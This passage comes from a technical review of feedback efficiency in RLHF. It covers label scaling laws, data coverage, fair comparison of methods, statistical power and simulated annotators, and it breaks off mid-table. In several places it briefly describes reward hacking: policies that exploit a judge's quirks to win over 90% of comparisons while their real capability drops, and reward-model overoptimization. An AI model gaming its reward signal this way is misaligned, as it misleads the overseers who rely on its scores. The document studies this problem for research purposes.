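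### The square-root-of-log law

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, take up the question Gao and colleagues left open, which is how the best achievable quality depends on the number of labels. Their answer is that the gain over the starting policy grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the furthest the policy may move from where it started. Only the smaller of the two terms matters. If K is the smaller, more labels don't help until the policy is allowed to move further.

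The theory behind this treats alignment as a selection problem. Imagine a large pool of possible responses. Each has a true reward drawn independently from one normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response a suitable answer with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs, which someone has picked without knowing the rewards, and the policy must then choose a suitable response. Aouad and colleagues prove that the average gain can't exceed

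σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof handles the labels and the KL budget separately, and both halves end in the same small calculation.

The half about labels starts from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. On average at most 2pM of them suit the prompt. The policy knows nothing about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. It can't do better, then, than the best of about N = 2pM random draws. To see how good that is, take any positive number t and look at exp(t × reward), with reward measured from the mean. Its value for the best draw is no more than the sum of its values for all N draws, and for a normal distribution each of these averages exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

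expected best draw ≤ (log N)/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log N)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 log N). The extra 1 in the theorem accounts for the option of falling back on an unlabelled response.

For the KL budget, begin with the starting policy, which chooses without any knowledge of the rewards. A standard inequality from information theory limits how much a policy at KL divergence K can raise the average of any quantity f: the new average is at most K plus the logarithm of the old average of exp(f). Put t × reward in place of f, and the result is

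t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t produces the same expression as before with K in place of log N, so the gain is at most σ√(2K).

Best-of-n selection gives a simple picture of why K and log M play the same role. Picking the best of n responses moves a policy by a KL divergence of about log n − 1, so a KL budget limits how many responses the policy can effectively choose among. The number of labels limits how many responses we have any information about. Each additional response to choose from helps less. For example, the best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution averages about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million averages about 4.9.

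Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to the ceiling. Without label noise, comparing every pair once in a fixed set of about √(2M) responses reveals their full ranking. The logarithm of √(2M) is half the logarithm of 2M, so for large budgets the guaranteed gain is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling. The same approach works with noisy labels if each response is scored by its share of wins.

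A factor of √2 in the gain corresponds to a very large difference in the number of labels. The gain guaranteed with 2 million labels is the same as the maximum possible with 1,000. Under the theorem, one way of choosing pairs could therefore do much better than another. For example, 1,000 error-free comparisons can rank a fixed set of about 45 responses, or find the best of 1,001 in a knockout tournament. However, the theorem doesn't cover tournaments, because each new pair depends on earlier results.

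### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from the public Arena site, generated 600 responses to each, and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, using best-of-n selection with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score at any n. They then repeated the test with a method that reweights the responses to imitate ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

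With error-free labels, a straight line in √log M explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in the peak score (R²), depending on the proxy and the selection method. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the error-free ones, the figure was 95% to 96%. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, these were the fits for four candidate curves:

| Gain grows in line with | R² |
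|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

This rules out growth in proportion to the number of labels, M, or to its square root, but it is only weak evidence for √log M over log M. Aouad and colleagues' statistical tests favour √log M for the two larger proxies with error-free labels, although log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The two curves are very similar. If they pass through the same points at 600 and 300,000 labels, they differ at 30 million by only about 10% of the total improvement.

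A good fit also doesn't show that the mechanism in the proof is at work. The theory treats a response that was never compared as completely unknown, but the test prompts in the experiment were all new, so the proxies could succeed only by generalising from one prompt to another. The theory represents all of that generalisation with a single number, p, which nobody measures directly. The gold scores also weren't normally distributed; they were skewed towards low values in the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined.

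The experiment increased the label budget by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so 600 labels covered only two prompts. A real project would spread 600 labels over hundreds of prompts, and if Hou and colleagues' result for mathematics holds more widely, it would get a better reward model for the same money. The curve for such a project probably starts higher and may well be flatter. The experiment also used no human labels and did not train a policy. Aouad and colleagues list both as future work.

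### What a thousand times more labels would buy

Suppose the law is right, labels are the limiting factor, and p can be ignored. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 labels then doubles the natural logarithm of the number of labels, from 6.9 to 13.8, so the gain rises by a factor of √2, or about 41%.

| Labels | Gain, relative to 1,000 labels |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 1.15 |
| 100,000 | 1.29 |
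| 1,000,000 | 1.41 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.53 |

Ignoring p matters when there are few labels. If only one labelled response in a hundred is relevant to a given prompt (p = 0.01), the ceiling rises by about 80% between 1,000 and 1,000,000 labels, because the first 1,000 include only about ten relevant responses to choose from.

The KL limit should grow with the number of labels, but slowly. A thousand times as many labels justify only about twice the KL divergence. A team that buys a much larger dataset and keeps its old KL limit may see no benefit and wrongly conclude that the extra labels were useless.

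With a curve this flat, label-savings ratios grow with the budget even when one method's relative advantage stays the same. Suppose method B's gain is 10% larger than method A's at every budget. To match B, A needs log M to be 21% larger. At 10,000 labels, that means about 69,000, a ratio of 7. At a million, it means about 18 million, a ratio of 18. This matters when a paper projects its savings to budgets beyond those it tested, as Asghari and colleagues do.

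### Coverage

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, start from nearly the opposite assumption. In their theory, the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response, so what annotators reveal about one response applies to all the others. All that remains is to estimate d weights. With n comparisons, the standard way of fitting a reward model has an error of at most

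C √((d + log(1/δ))/n)

with probability 1 − δ, where C is a constant. Four times as many labels halve the error.

The theory, however, counts an error in a feature's weight only to the extent that the compared responses differed in that feature. Suppose that in every pair of answers to tenants, either both quoted the law or neither did. The labels then contain no information about how much people value legal quotations, so the fitted weight could be anything. A policy that maximises the score might fill its answers with legal quotations. Zhu and colleagues construct cases in which such a policy performs worse than the best policy by a fixed amount on average, however many labels there are.

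The data in this example lacks coverage, meaning that it includes too few responses of the kind the best policy would give. Zhu and colleagues address this with pessimism, which lowers the scores of responses that resemble little in the data. If the data covers the best policy's responses well enough, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks at the rate in the formula above. The KL penalty is a crude version of the same idea, because it keeps the policy close to its starting point.

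Coverage depends on which responses are labelled, as well as how many. If the best kind of answer turns up once in 10,000 responses from the starting policy, a dataset of 1,000 pairs has an 18% chance of containing at least one example. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, no method can avoid this problem if it learns only from pairs generated by the starting policy. If a different model generated the responses, that model's coverage matters instead.

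In standard reinforcement learning, getting within ε of the best policy takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², so halving the shortfall takes four times the data. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) describes recent proofs that the number is proportional to only 1/ε when the goal includes a KL penalty and the data covers the target policy, so halving the shortfall takes twice the data. The penalty makes the best policy spread its probability smoothly across responses instead of always picking the top one, so small errors in the scores do less damage. But this shortfall is measured against the best policy under the penalty, which may be noticeably worse than the best policy overall.

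These theories predict different learning curves. If there is only a fixed set of weights to learn, performance climbs quickly and then levels off, but if every response has its own reward, there is always a better one to find and performance keeps rising slowly. Aouad and colleagues didn't fit a curve of the first kind, but their results allow a rough comparison. If the shortfall from the final level shrank as 1/√n, about 90% of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 labels would come by 30,000. On the √log M curve, which fitted their results very well, only about two-thirds comes by then. Slow, continuing growth therefore looks closer to the truth, at least in that experiment.

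### What the bounds leave out

A developer can't use any of these results to work out how many labels to buy. Zhu and colleagues' formula contains a constant C that depends on the problem. For a reward model with 4,000 features and 40,000 labels, the square root in the formula is 0.32, which can't be converted into a win rate without C. Aouad and colleagues' formula needs σ and p, and finding them would require an experiment much like the one the developer wanted to avoid. The lower bounds describe worst cases, some of them built to be hard, and real prompts and responses may be much easier.

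The theories also assume that all the labels reflect one true reward, so that disagreement between annotators is only noise that averages out. If two groups of people want different things, more labels will give a more precise estimate of their average preference but won't bring the policy closer to satisfying either group.

A developer can run a pilot and fit a curve to the results. Training at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 labels would show whether more labels still help and roughly how much doubling them improves performance at that scale. It would be little help in predicting performance at a million labels. Aouad and colleagues trained ten models across a 500-fold range of budgets, using a judge that was not subject to fatigue, and could still barely tell which of two candidate curves fit better.

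## What makes a comparison of feedback efficiency fair?

The gap between two learning curves shows which method is more feedback-efficient only if nothing but the method differs and the gap is larger than the noise. Both conditions are hard to meet. In *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation*, Lüth, Bungert and colleagues (2023) reviewed research on choosing which images to label and found no earlier study that avoided all five errors on their list.

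### Changing one thing at a time

Both methods should start from the same model and use the same prompts. A model that already answers tenants' questions well needs few labels to reach a given win rate, so if only one method started from it, that method would wrongly get the credit. Li points out that papers on new training algorithms use different starting models, datasets and tests, so comparing results across papers is unreliable. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, used a tighter design to test whether active selection helps online DPO. They kept the prompts, the starting model, the way of generating responses and the amount of training the same, and changed only the judge that supplied the labels and the rule for choosing pairs.

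The same annotators should label for both methods, under the same instructions, because more careful annotators can make a method look more efficient. Suppose one group accidentally picks the response it likes less one time in ten, and another does so one time in five. On close pairs, their labels keep 80% and 60% of the true signal. The number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the signal, so the second group needs (0.8/0.6)², or about 1.8 times as many. If each group labeled for a different method, two identical methods would appear to have a label-savings ratio of about 1.8. Researchers can prevent this by shuffling both methods' pairs into one queue, without showing which method each pair came from. If one method uses rankings and the other uses pairs, the instructions have to differ, and annotator hours are then a fairer budget than the number of answers.

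A method for choosing what to label also has to beat random selection, and the random baseline should be as strong as possible. Oh and colleagues had their random baseline draw from the same fresh responses as their active method. If the baseline had drawn from an old, fixed dataset, the measured gain from active selection would have included the benefit of labelling current outputs. Lüth and colleagues found that, with a little tuning, their random baseline exceeded the scores originally published for several recent active methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small images. Some of those published gains may therefore have come from comparing a new method with a poorly tuned baseline.

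### Equal tuning effort

Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate or the β in DPO. Giving both methods the same values can make a comparison unfair, because those values may work well for one method and poorly for the other.

The clearest evidence comes from research on optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters at each step of training. Researchers measure an optimizer's speedup like a label-savings ratio, but they count the text needed to reach a given loss instead of labels. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW, the standard choice, with ten alternatives. One alternative, Lion, worked best with a weight decay (a setting that shrinks the parameters during training) of about 0.6, while AdamW worked best at about 0.1, so any shared value would have hurt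 at least one of them.

Many papers had claimed that other optimizers were up to twice as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that AdamW became up to twice as fast when they tuned only the learning rate in a recipe that several of those papers had used. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the speedup fell to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

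Equal tuning effort means giving each method the same number of attempts, over a range of hyperparameter values that suits it. Li kept to published default settings for the DPO variants, whereas *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) describes tuning DPO and related methods equally. For each method, the researchers tried at least six values of β, picked the best learning rate for each value, and plotted quality against KL divergence. The plot also shows whether a method wins only by moving further from the starting model.

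Settings that work at one label budget may not work at another. If the best KL limit grows with the number of labels, as the square-root-of-log law implies, then settings tuned on 1,000 labels may limit a method's performance at 100,000. Tuning at both the smallest and largest budgets would reveal this problem.

### Whole learning curves

The best method can change with the budget. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) simulated 100 items with hidden scores and tested how well different methods recovered the scores from noisy comparisons. They tried budgets from 500 to 20,000 comparisons and repeated the simulation with 100 random seeds. Their own method, which pairs items when the outcome is hard to predict, needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons and led over most of the range. Above about 15,000, a method that compares every item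 with every other did better, so the winner at 5,000 comparisons was different from the winner at 20,000. The simulation involved no language model, so the crossover could come at a very different budget in RLHF, or not at all.

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos report that their method is 83% more data-efficient at the crossover, based on 2,500 comparisons versus 15,000. This is a label-savings ratio of 6.

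Taking a whole curve from the checkpoints of one long online run saves labels, but it can bias the comparison. Wen and colleagues found that two optimizers can swap ranks late in training, when the learning rate falls. At a checkpoint in the middle of a long run, the learning rate is still high, while a run planned to end there would already have lowered it. Checkpoints may therefore understate how well an online method performs at small budgets, compared with an offline method retrained for each budget. One or two short online runs, planned to end at a small budget, would show whether this matters.

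### Judges, capabilities and waiting time

The judge that scores the finished models should not have been used to train them. Otherwise a method can score well by exploiting that judge's quirks. Oh et al. scored each policy with the judge it had trained on, and the weakest judge, a small model called DeBERTa, gave some policies win rates above 90%. The same policies' accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning had fallen by more than 10%, which the researchers caught only because they also ran seven such tests. A judge from another model family gives some protection, though AI judges can share biases.

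A fair comparison reports feedback, time and computing separately. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, one round of choosing pairs, labelling them and updating the policy took about 20.2 times as long with active selection as with random selection. A hospital paying specialists to compare answers might accept that delay, but a company using a cheap AI judge almost certainly wouldn't. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) shows that the choice of measure also matters when comparing optimizers. Muon did better than its competitor on all four workloads tested when both used the same amount of data. When both had the same amount of time, the winner depended on model size, batch size and software.

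Collecting labels in rounds also adds waiting time. Random pairs can all go to annotators on the first day, but Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos's method needs the results of each round before it can choose the next pairs. If annotators return one batch a day, 20 rounds take four working weeks, however few labels each round contains.

A planned budget can also differ from what a method used. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes a comparison that gave three automated machine learning systems the same time limit. Two of them stopped when the time ran out, but the third, the researchers' own, checked the limit only when deciding whether to continue its loop. Reporting the actual running time next to the limit was enough to expose the problem. The same precaution works for labels, since annotators also spend time on ties and on pairs that researchers later discard.

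### Counting every label

A method's budget should include the labels that developers used to set it up. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) made this argument in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, when researchers were reporting that language models could learn a task from a handful of examples. Many of those results relied on much larger labelled sets to choose prompts and hyperparameters. Perez and colleagues proposed comparing such methods with ordinary training on the same total number of examples, including those used for tuning. When they tuned one leading method without the extra examples, its performance dropped by 2–10% across eight tasks.

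In RLHF, the labels most likely to go uncounted are those used for pilot runs, hyperparameter comparisons and checkpoint selection. Counting them can reverse a result. In an invented example, offline method A reaches the target with 8,000 labels, and online method B reaches it with 2,000. The developers try six settings for each method and have annotators judge 500 test comparisons per setting. If A reuses its 8,000 labels for every setting while B collects 2,000 new ones each time, A uses 11,000 labels in total and B uses 15,000.

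| Labels counted | Method A | Method B | Label-savings ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 8,000 | 2,000 | 4 |
| Adding the test comparisons | 11,000 | 5,000 | 2.2 |
| Adding the other five training runs | 11,000 | 15,000 | 0.7 |

The last row is so unfavourable to method B because A can reuse its 8,000 labels for every setting, while each setting of B leads to different responses, which need new labels. Lüth and colleagues call the same difficulty in active selection the "validation paradox", because finding the best way to save labels on a task uses up the labels it was meant to save.

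A developer can avoid most of the labeling needed for tuning if good settings carry over between tasks. Lüth and colleagues tested this by choosing settings on three datasets and applying the methods to two others. If a method still does well on the new datasets, a comparison can reasonably leave out the labels used to develop it, but any labels used for tuning on the new task still count. In Lüth and colleagues' experiments, the tuning set had five times as many images as the starting budget.

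Labels that researchers collect only to measure the finished models don't count toward a method's label budget, because someone who later uses the method won't need them. They do count as soon as they influence which model the researchers keep. This is easy to overlook in experiments with simulated annotators, where extra labels cost almost nothing.

### How many test prompts

A win rate is an average over a sample of prompts, so it comes with a standard error, a measure of how far it would typically move with a different sample:

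standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a win rate p measured on n prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a win rate near 50% on 500 prompts, this is √(0.25/500), or about 2.2 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so a measured win rate of 52% is compatible with a true win rate of about 48% to 56%.

Comparing two methods adds their errors together. If each method faces a common opponent on its own 500 prompts, the standard error of the difference is √(2.2² + 2.2²), or about 3.2 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for planning such a test. For two independent samples with one response per prompt, it reduces to

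n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of A + variance of B)/δ²

where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ if it exists. Near 50%, each variance is 0.25. Detecting a 2-point difference therefore takes 7.85 × 0.5/0.0004, or about 9,800 comparisons per method. With 500 per method, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is about 9 points.

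Testing both methods on the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed. Some prompts are hard for almost any model, and comparing the methods prompt by prompt cancels out that shared difficulty. If the two methods' results correlate at 0.5, the requirement halves to about 4,900 prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that halving is a good rule of thumb for many tests. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference is about 11 points with separate samples and 8 with paired ones. Pairing the samples and also averaging over many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4 points. Wang's data come entirely from tests with right and wrong answers, so win rates may not benefit as much.

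Judging the two methods' responses directly against each other takes even fewer comparisons. If method A beats a common opponent 52% of the time and method B beats it 50% of the time, then under the Bradley-Terry model A should beat B 52% of the time. Distinguishing 52% from 50% takes about 4,900 direct comparisons, while comparing each method with the common opponent on independent samples takes about 19,600 in total. A common opponent makes it easier to place several methods and budgets on one scale, so direct comparisons are most useful for confirming a result at one or two important points on the curve.

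Generating several responses to each prompt helps when prompts are scarce and judging takes little effort. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, generating ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. With human judges, each extra answer takes as much work to judge as an answer to a new question. By the same formula, using those judgements on 1,980 different questions would lower the smallest detectable difference to about 4.2 points.

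All these numbers assume that the prompts are independent. DROP is a reading test with many questions about each passage, and when Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error tripled. Prompts from the same conversation create the same problem, as do hundreds of verdicts from one annotator. If the standard error triples, 500 comparisons give about as much precision as 55 independent ones.

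### Variation between training runs

Using more test prompts gives a more precise score for one trained model, but training the model again would give a different score. This is because training involves random choices, such as the order of the data and, in online methods, the responses the policy generates. A number called the seed determines these choices, so training with different seeds shows how much the score varies by chance.

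That contribution can be large. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports training the same small model five times on the same data with the same settings, and its harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), the typical spread between seeds in a measure of political agreement ranged from 0.012 to 0.076 across three models and five training procedures, and DPO generally reduced it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that variation between runs is roughly twice the sampling error that papers usually quote. Li fixed a bug that had made different seeds give identical results, then trained a 3-billion-parameter model twice with DPO. It scored 16.5% and 12.4% on the same maths test.

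Suppose each method's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds. With three runs per method, the difference between two methods' average scores has a standard error of √(2 × 2²/3), or 1.6 points, from seed variation, even with unlimited test prompts. Detecting a 2-point difference with 80% power would take about 16 runs per method. Li estimates that five runs per method are enough to detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations with 80% power, but the standard calculation gives about 26. Five runs per method can reliably detect only differences of about two standard deviations or more.

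In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a set of 26 video games for testing how well algorithms learn from little data. Published results mostly came from three or five runs, but reliably estimating the median score took 50 to 100. On another set of games, some published improvements had only a 50–70% chance of beating the older method on a randomly chosen game.

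Few laboratories can do 100 runs, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting an interval for every score and using the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. Detecting the same improvement takes far fewer runs with this average than with the median. Results probably vary less between runs when finetuning a language model than when learning a game from scratch, but the differences between methods are often small too.

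A fair comparison should look at individual runs as well as the interquartile mean, since the runs that the mean drops may be the most important. When Oh and colleagues trained the small model Gemma-2B to be harmless, using random selection and a safety-specific judge, its accuracy on standard tests fell by an average of 9.55 points, with a standard deviation of 15.90, and some runs collapsed. With active selection, accuracy rose by an average of 0.06 points, with a standard deviation of 0.36. Active selection's main benefit here was preventing collapse, which neither the win rate nor a trimmed average would have shown.

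Each repeated run also needs a fresh sample of labels. If every seed trains on the same 1,000 labels, the spread between runs doesn't show how the method would do on another 1,000. Similarly, if every run is tested on the same prompts, the spread doesn't include variation from the choice of prompts, as Wang explains.

### Picking a winner from many candidates

The more methods researchers test, the more likely it is that one looks good by chance. Li compared 19 variants of DPO with the original, using five seeds each. The best, ORPO, scored 4.1 points higher, with a p-value of 0.013, meaning that a difference this large would appear about 1.3% of the time if the two methods were equally good. In a study of ORPO alone, that would pass the usual 5% threshold. But 19 independent tests at that threshold have a 62% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Li therefore used the Bonferroni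 correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. ORPO's p-value was above the corrected threshold of 0.0026, so its improvement was not statistically significant.

ORPO may still be better than DPO, because the correction is strict and five runs per method are unlikely to detect any but very large differences. A sensible next step would be to rerun only those two methods with new seeds, which would need no correction.

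Choosing the setting with the best score and then reporting that same score creates a related error. If ten equally good settings each have a win rate measured on a separate set of 500 prompts, the highest win rate will on average be 3.4 points too high. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), which calls this the winner's curse, tests whether different ways of reporting scores lead to the right conclusion about whether tuning helped. The simplest protection is to choose the setting on one set of prompts and report its score on another.

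The choice of checkpoint can also make a comparison unfair. Agarwal and colleagues found that some papers reported an algorithm's highest score during training, while others reported its score at the end. One published comparison ranked an algorithm called CURL above an older one called DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by the rule used for CURL, DER scored far higher than CURL's published result.

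### Why label-savings ratios are fragile

Learning curves are so flat that a small error in performance can become a large error in the number of labels. If performance rises by 1 point each time the labels double, a 2-point error corresponds to two doublings, or a fourfold error in the number of labels. In general, if performance rises by s points per doubling, an error of e points multiplies or divides the ratio of label counts by 2^(e/s).

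The table applies this to the 95% margin of error for two methods tested on separate prompts near a 50% win rate. It leaves out variation between training runs.

| Test prompts per method | Margin of error in the difference | Error in the ratio at 1 point per doubling | Error in the ratio at 3 points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | ±6.2 points | Factor of 73 | Factor of 4.2 |
| 2,000 | ±3.1 points | Factor of 8.6 | Factor of 2.0 |
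| 9,800 | ±1.4 points | Factor of 2.6 | Factor of 1.4 |

With 500 prompts and a curve that rises 1 point per doubling, a measured ratio of 10 means the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.14 to more than 700. Even with 9,800 prompts, it could be anywhere from about 4 to 26. Using three training runs per method, with the 2-point spread between seeds assumed above, would add an error of up to a factor of nine. The 3.4 points gained by luck from picking the best of ten settings would look like a tenfold saving in feedback.

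Fitting a smooth curve through the results at several budgets reduces the error, because every point then contributes to the estimate. Measuring the ratio where the slower method's curve is still steep also helps.

An experiment can often support only a range for how many labels a method saves. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trains a small classifier on 500 labels and uses it to label the rest of the data. To measure the savings, the researchers also trained DPO on 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 original labels. For every model size tested, training on original labels overtook training on the classifier's labels somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 original labels, so the label-savings ratio is between 2 and 5.

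A ratio is even less reliable when it is projected beyond the numbers of labels tested. Asghari and colleagues matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000, a measured ratio of more than 10. They also project that 1 million labels would match offline RLHF trained on 1 billion, a ratio of 1,000. Going from 200,000 to 1 billion takes about 12.3 doublings. If each doubling added the same gain, but that gain were 10% smaller than estimated, offline RLHF would need about 2.6 billion labels. If its performance levelled off before then, it might never match the other method, and there would be no ratio to calculate.

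### A checklist for reading a comparison

1. Did both methods use the same starting model, prompts, annotators and instructions?
2. Did each method get the same amount of tuning, over values that suit it?
3. Is the baseline strong, and does it differ from the new method only in the feature being tested?
4. Are there results at several budgets, and do the curves cross?
5. Does the label count include pilots, tuning and the choice of checkpoint?
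6. Did a judge that took no part in training score the models, on new prompts?
7. Did the researchers check that other abilities survived?
8. Are computing costs and waiting time listed separately from labels?
9. Is the difference larger than the combined error from test prompts and training seeds, after allowing for the number of methods and settings tried?
10. Does the label-savings ratio come with a target performance and a range, and does it stay within the budgets tested?

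## Can simulated annotators stand in for people in these experiments?

A comparison that met that whole checklist would need many labels. Suppose researchers want learning curves for two offline methods at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 labels, with five training runs at each point and fresh labels for every run. They would need 310,000 labels, before any tuning. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, paid crowdworkers about $300 per 1,000 comparisons, so the labels would cost $93,000. Having people judge the 50 finished models, at $242 each, would add about $12,000. *AlpacaFarm* also simulated annotators by prompting language models to choose between two responses. These cost $6 per 1,000 comparisons, so all 310,000 labels would cost under $1,900.

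Because of that difference, most studies of feedback efficiency simulate their annotators. Another laboratory can also rerun a simulator, but it can't rehire the same people and count on the same judgments. However, a method that reduces the number of labels needed from a simulator may not reduce the number needed from people.

### Programs, gold models and prompted language models

In simulated robotics and video games, the annotator can be a program that compares two clips of behavior and picks the one with the higher total reward, using the task's true reward, such as the game score. Researchers call this program an oracle or a scripted teacher. It makes no mistakes, and researchers can also use the true reward to measure exactly how well the finished policy performs. But this works only on tasks whose reward somebody has already written down, and those tasks don't need human feedback.

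Chat tasks have no programmed reward, so Gao et al. and Aouad et al. used a "gold" reward model instead. Both groups treated its scores as the truth, so their experiments can't detect its errors.

A general-purpose language model can also stand in for human annotators if a prompt explains what a good response looks like. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes this as a common way to evaluate chat models, one that agrees reasonably well with people's judgments. Oh and colleagues used reward models as judges in most of their experiments on active selection and also tried GPT-5.

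### An early test with people and a program

Christiano and colleagues ran the same method with people and with a simulated annotator, or oracle. On eight simulated robotics tasks, people gave 700 labels per task and the oracle gave 350, 700 or 1,400. With 700 labels, the policies nearly matched ones trained directly on the true reward. With 1,400 oracle labels, they slightly outperformed the ones trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward function also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to success.

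Human labels ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient, depending on the task. The exception was a task with a robot called Ant, where people's labels worked much better than the oracle's. The annotators had been told to prefer clips of the robot standing upright, which guided training better than the programmed reward's bonus for staying upright.

On seven Atari games, people gave 5,500 labels per game. Training on these labels usually worked as well as training on the same number of oracle labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as training on 40% fewer oracle labels (about 3,300). Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels fell short because people made mistakes, different contractors applied different standards, and uneven labelling rates bunched the labels up in a few stages of training. In Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never got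 past the first level, possibly because clips of one or two seconds are confusing in that game. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, and training on their labels worked better than training on the game's own score.

These comparisons are less precise than they look because each human result comes from a single training run, while the oracle's results are averages of five runs for robots and three for games. The researchers themselves provided the human labels for two of the robot tasks. They also removed a penalty for large torques from the robots' rewards, because people can't see torque in a video and so couldn't have applied the same standard as the oracle.

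In the method's best-known result, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with about 900 of their own labels, collected in less than an hour. They chose the backflip because it was unclear how to write a reward for it. Without a reward, no program could have supplied the labels, so the result can't be compared with one from a simulated annotator.

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. The full method drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and sent people the pairs on which three reward models disagreed most. On some tasks, this selection gave worse results than choosing pairs at random. Collecting all the labels at the start of training also did badly. In Pong, it sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which led to very long rallies. All of these tests used oracle labels,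 so the paper's evidence on which pairs to label, and when, doesn't come from people.

### Adding mistakes on purpose

An oracle is an unrealistically good annotator. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences, gave it some human weaknesses. They started from the Bradley-Terry formula with one extra term:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(βR1) / (exp(βR1) + exp(βR2))

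R1 and R2 are the total rewards in the two clips, and β sets how reliably the annotator picks the better one. At β = 0 every choice is a coin toss, and as β grows the annotator becomes an oracle. Lee and colleagues tested the oracle and five variants, each with a single change:

| Simulated annotator | Difference from the oracle |
|---|---|
| Noisy | Chooses at random according to the formula, with β = 1 |
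| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer one time in ten |
| Short-sighted | Gives each moment of a clip 10% less weight than the next |
| Skipping | Discards a pair if both clips earn less than a tenth of the current policy's average |
| Tying | Marks two clips as equal if their rewards differ by less than the same threshold |

The short-sighted annotator imitates people who mostly remember the end of a clip. It gives the last ten steps of a 50-step clip about 65% of the weight.

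Lee and colleagues used these annotators to compare PEBBLE, a newer algorithm, with an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. They ran each ten times on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. PEBBLE did better in most environments, and they report no kind of error that reversed the order. But the errors had a large effect on both methods, which often performed poorly with the noisy and mistaken annotators. On the harder walking task, the skipping and tying annotators were more useful than the oracle, so a perfect answer to every question isn't necessarily the best feedback.

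The benchmark contains no human labels, so it can't show which of the five annotators is most like a person. Real people also combine these weaknesses, while each simulated annotator has only one.

### Do people and simulators rank methods the same way?

Dubois and colleagues tested this for language models by running several methods twice, once with simulated labels and judges and once with human ones. Their simulator was a pool of 13 annotators, made by prompting GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model, Davinci003, in different ways. The pool agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%).

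For training, Dubois and colleagues also reversed a quarter of the simulated labels at random, because a single GPT-4 prompt was too consistent, even though it agreed with people as often as the pool did. Its individual choices differed from its own majority choice about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people. Optimizing harder against the reward model eventually lowered the win rate with human labels, but the win rate kept rising with GPT-4's labels. Best-of-n sampling with 1,024 responses also looked much better than PPO with GPT-4's labels, whereas people preferred PPO. Adding the noise brought overoptimization back, but 25% was chosen as the lowest noise level tested that produced this effect, so the result doesn't independently confirm that the simulator is realistic.

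The table gives win rates against Davinci003 for the six models that they trained and evaluated both ways:

| Model | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
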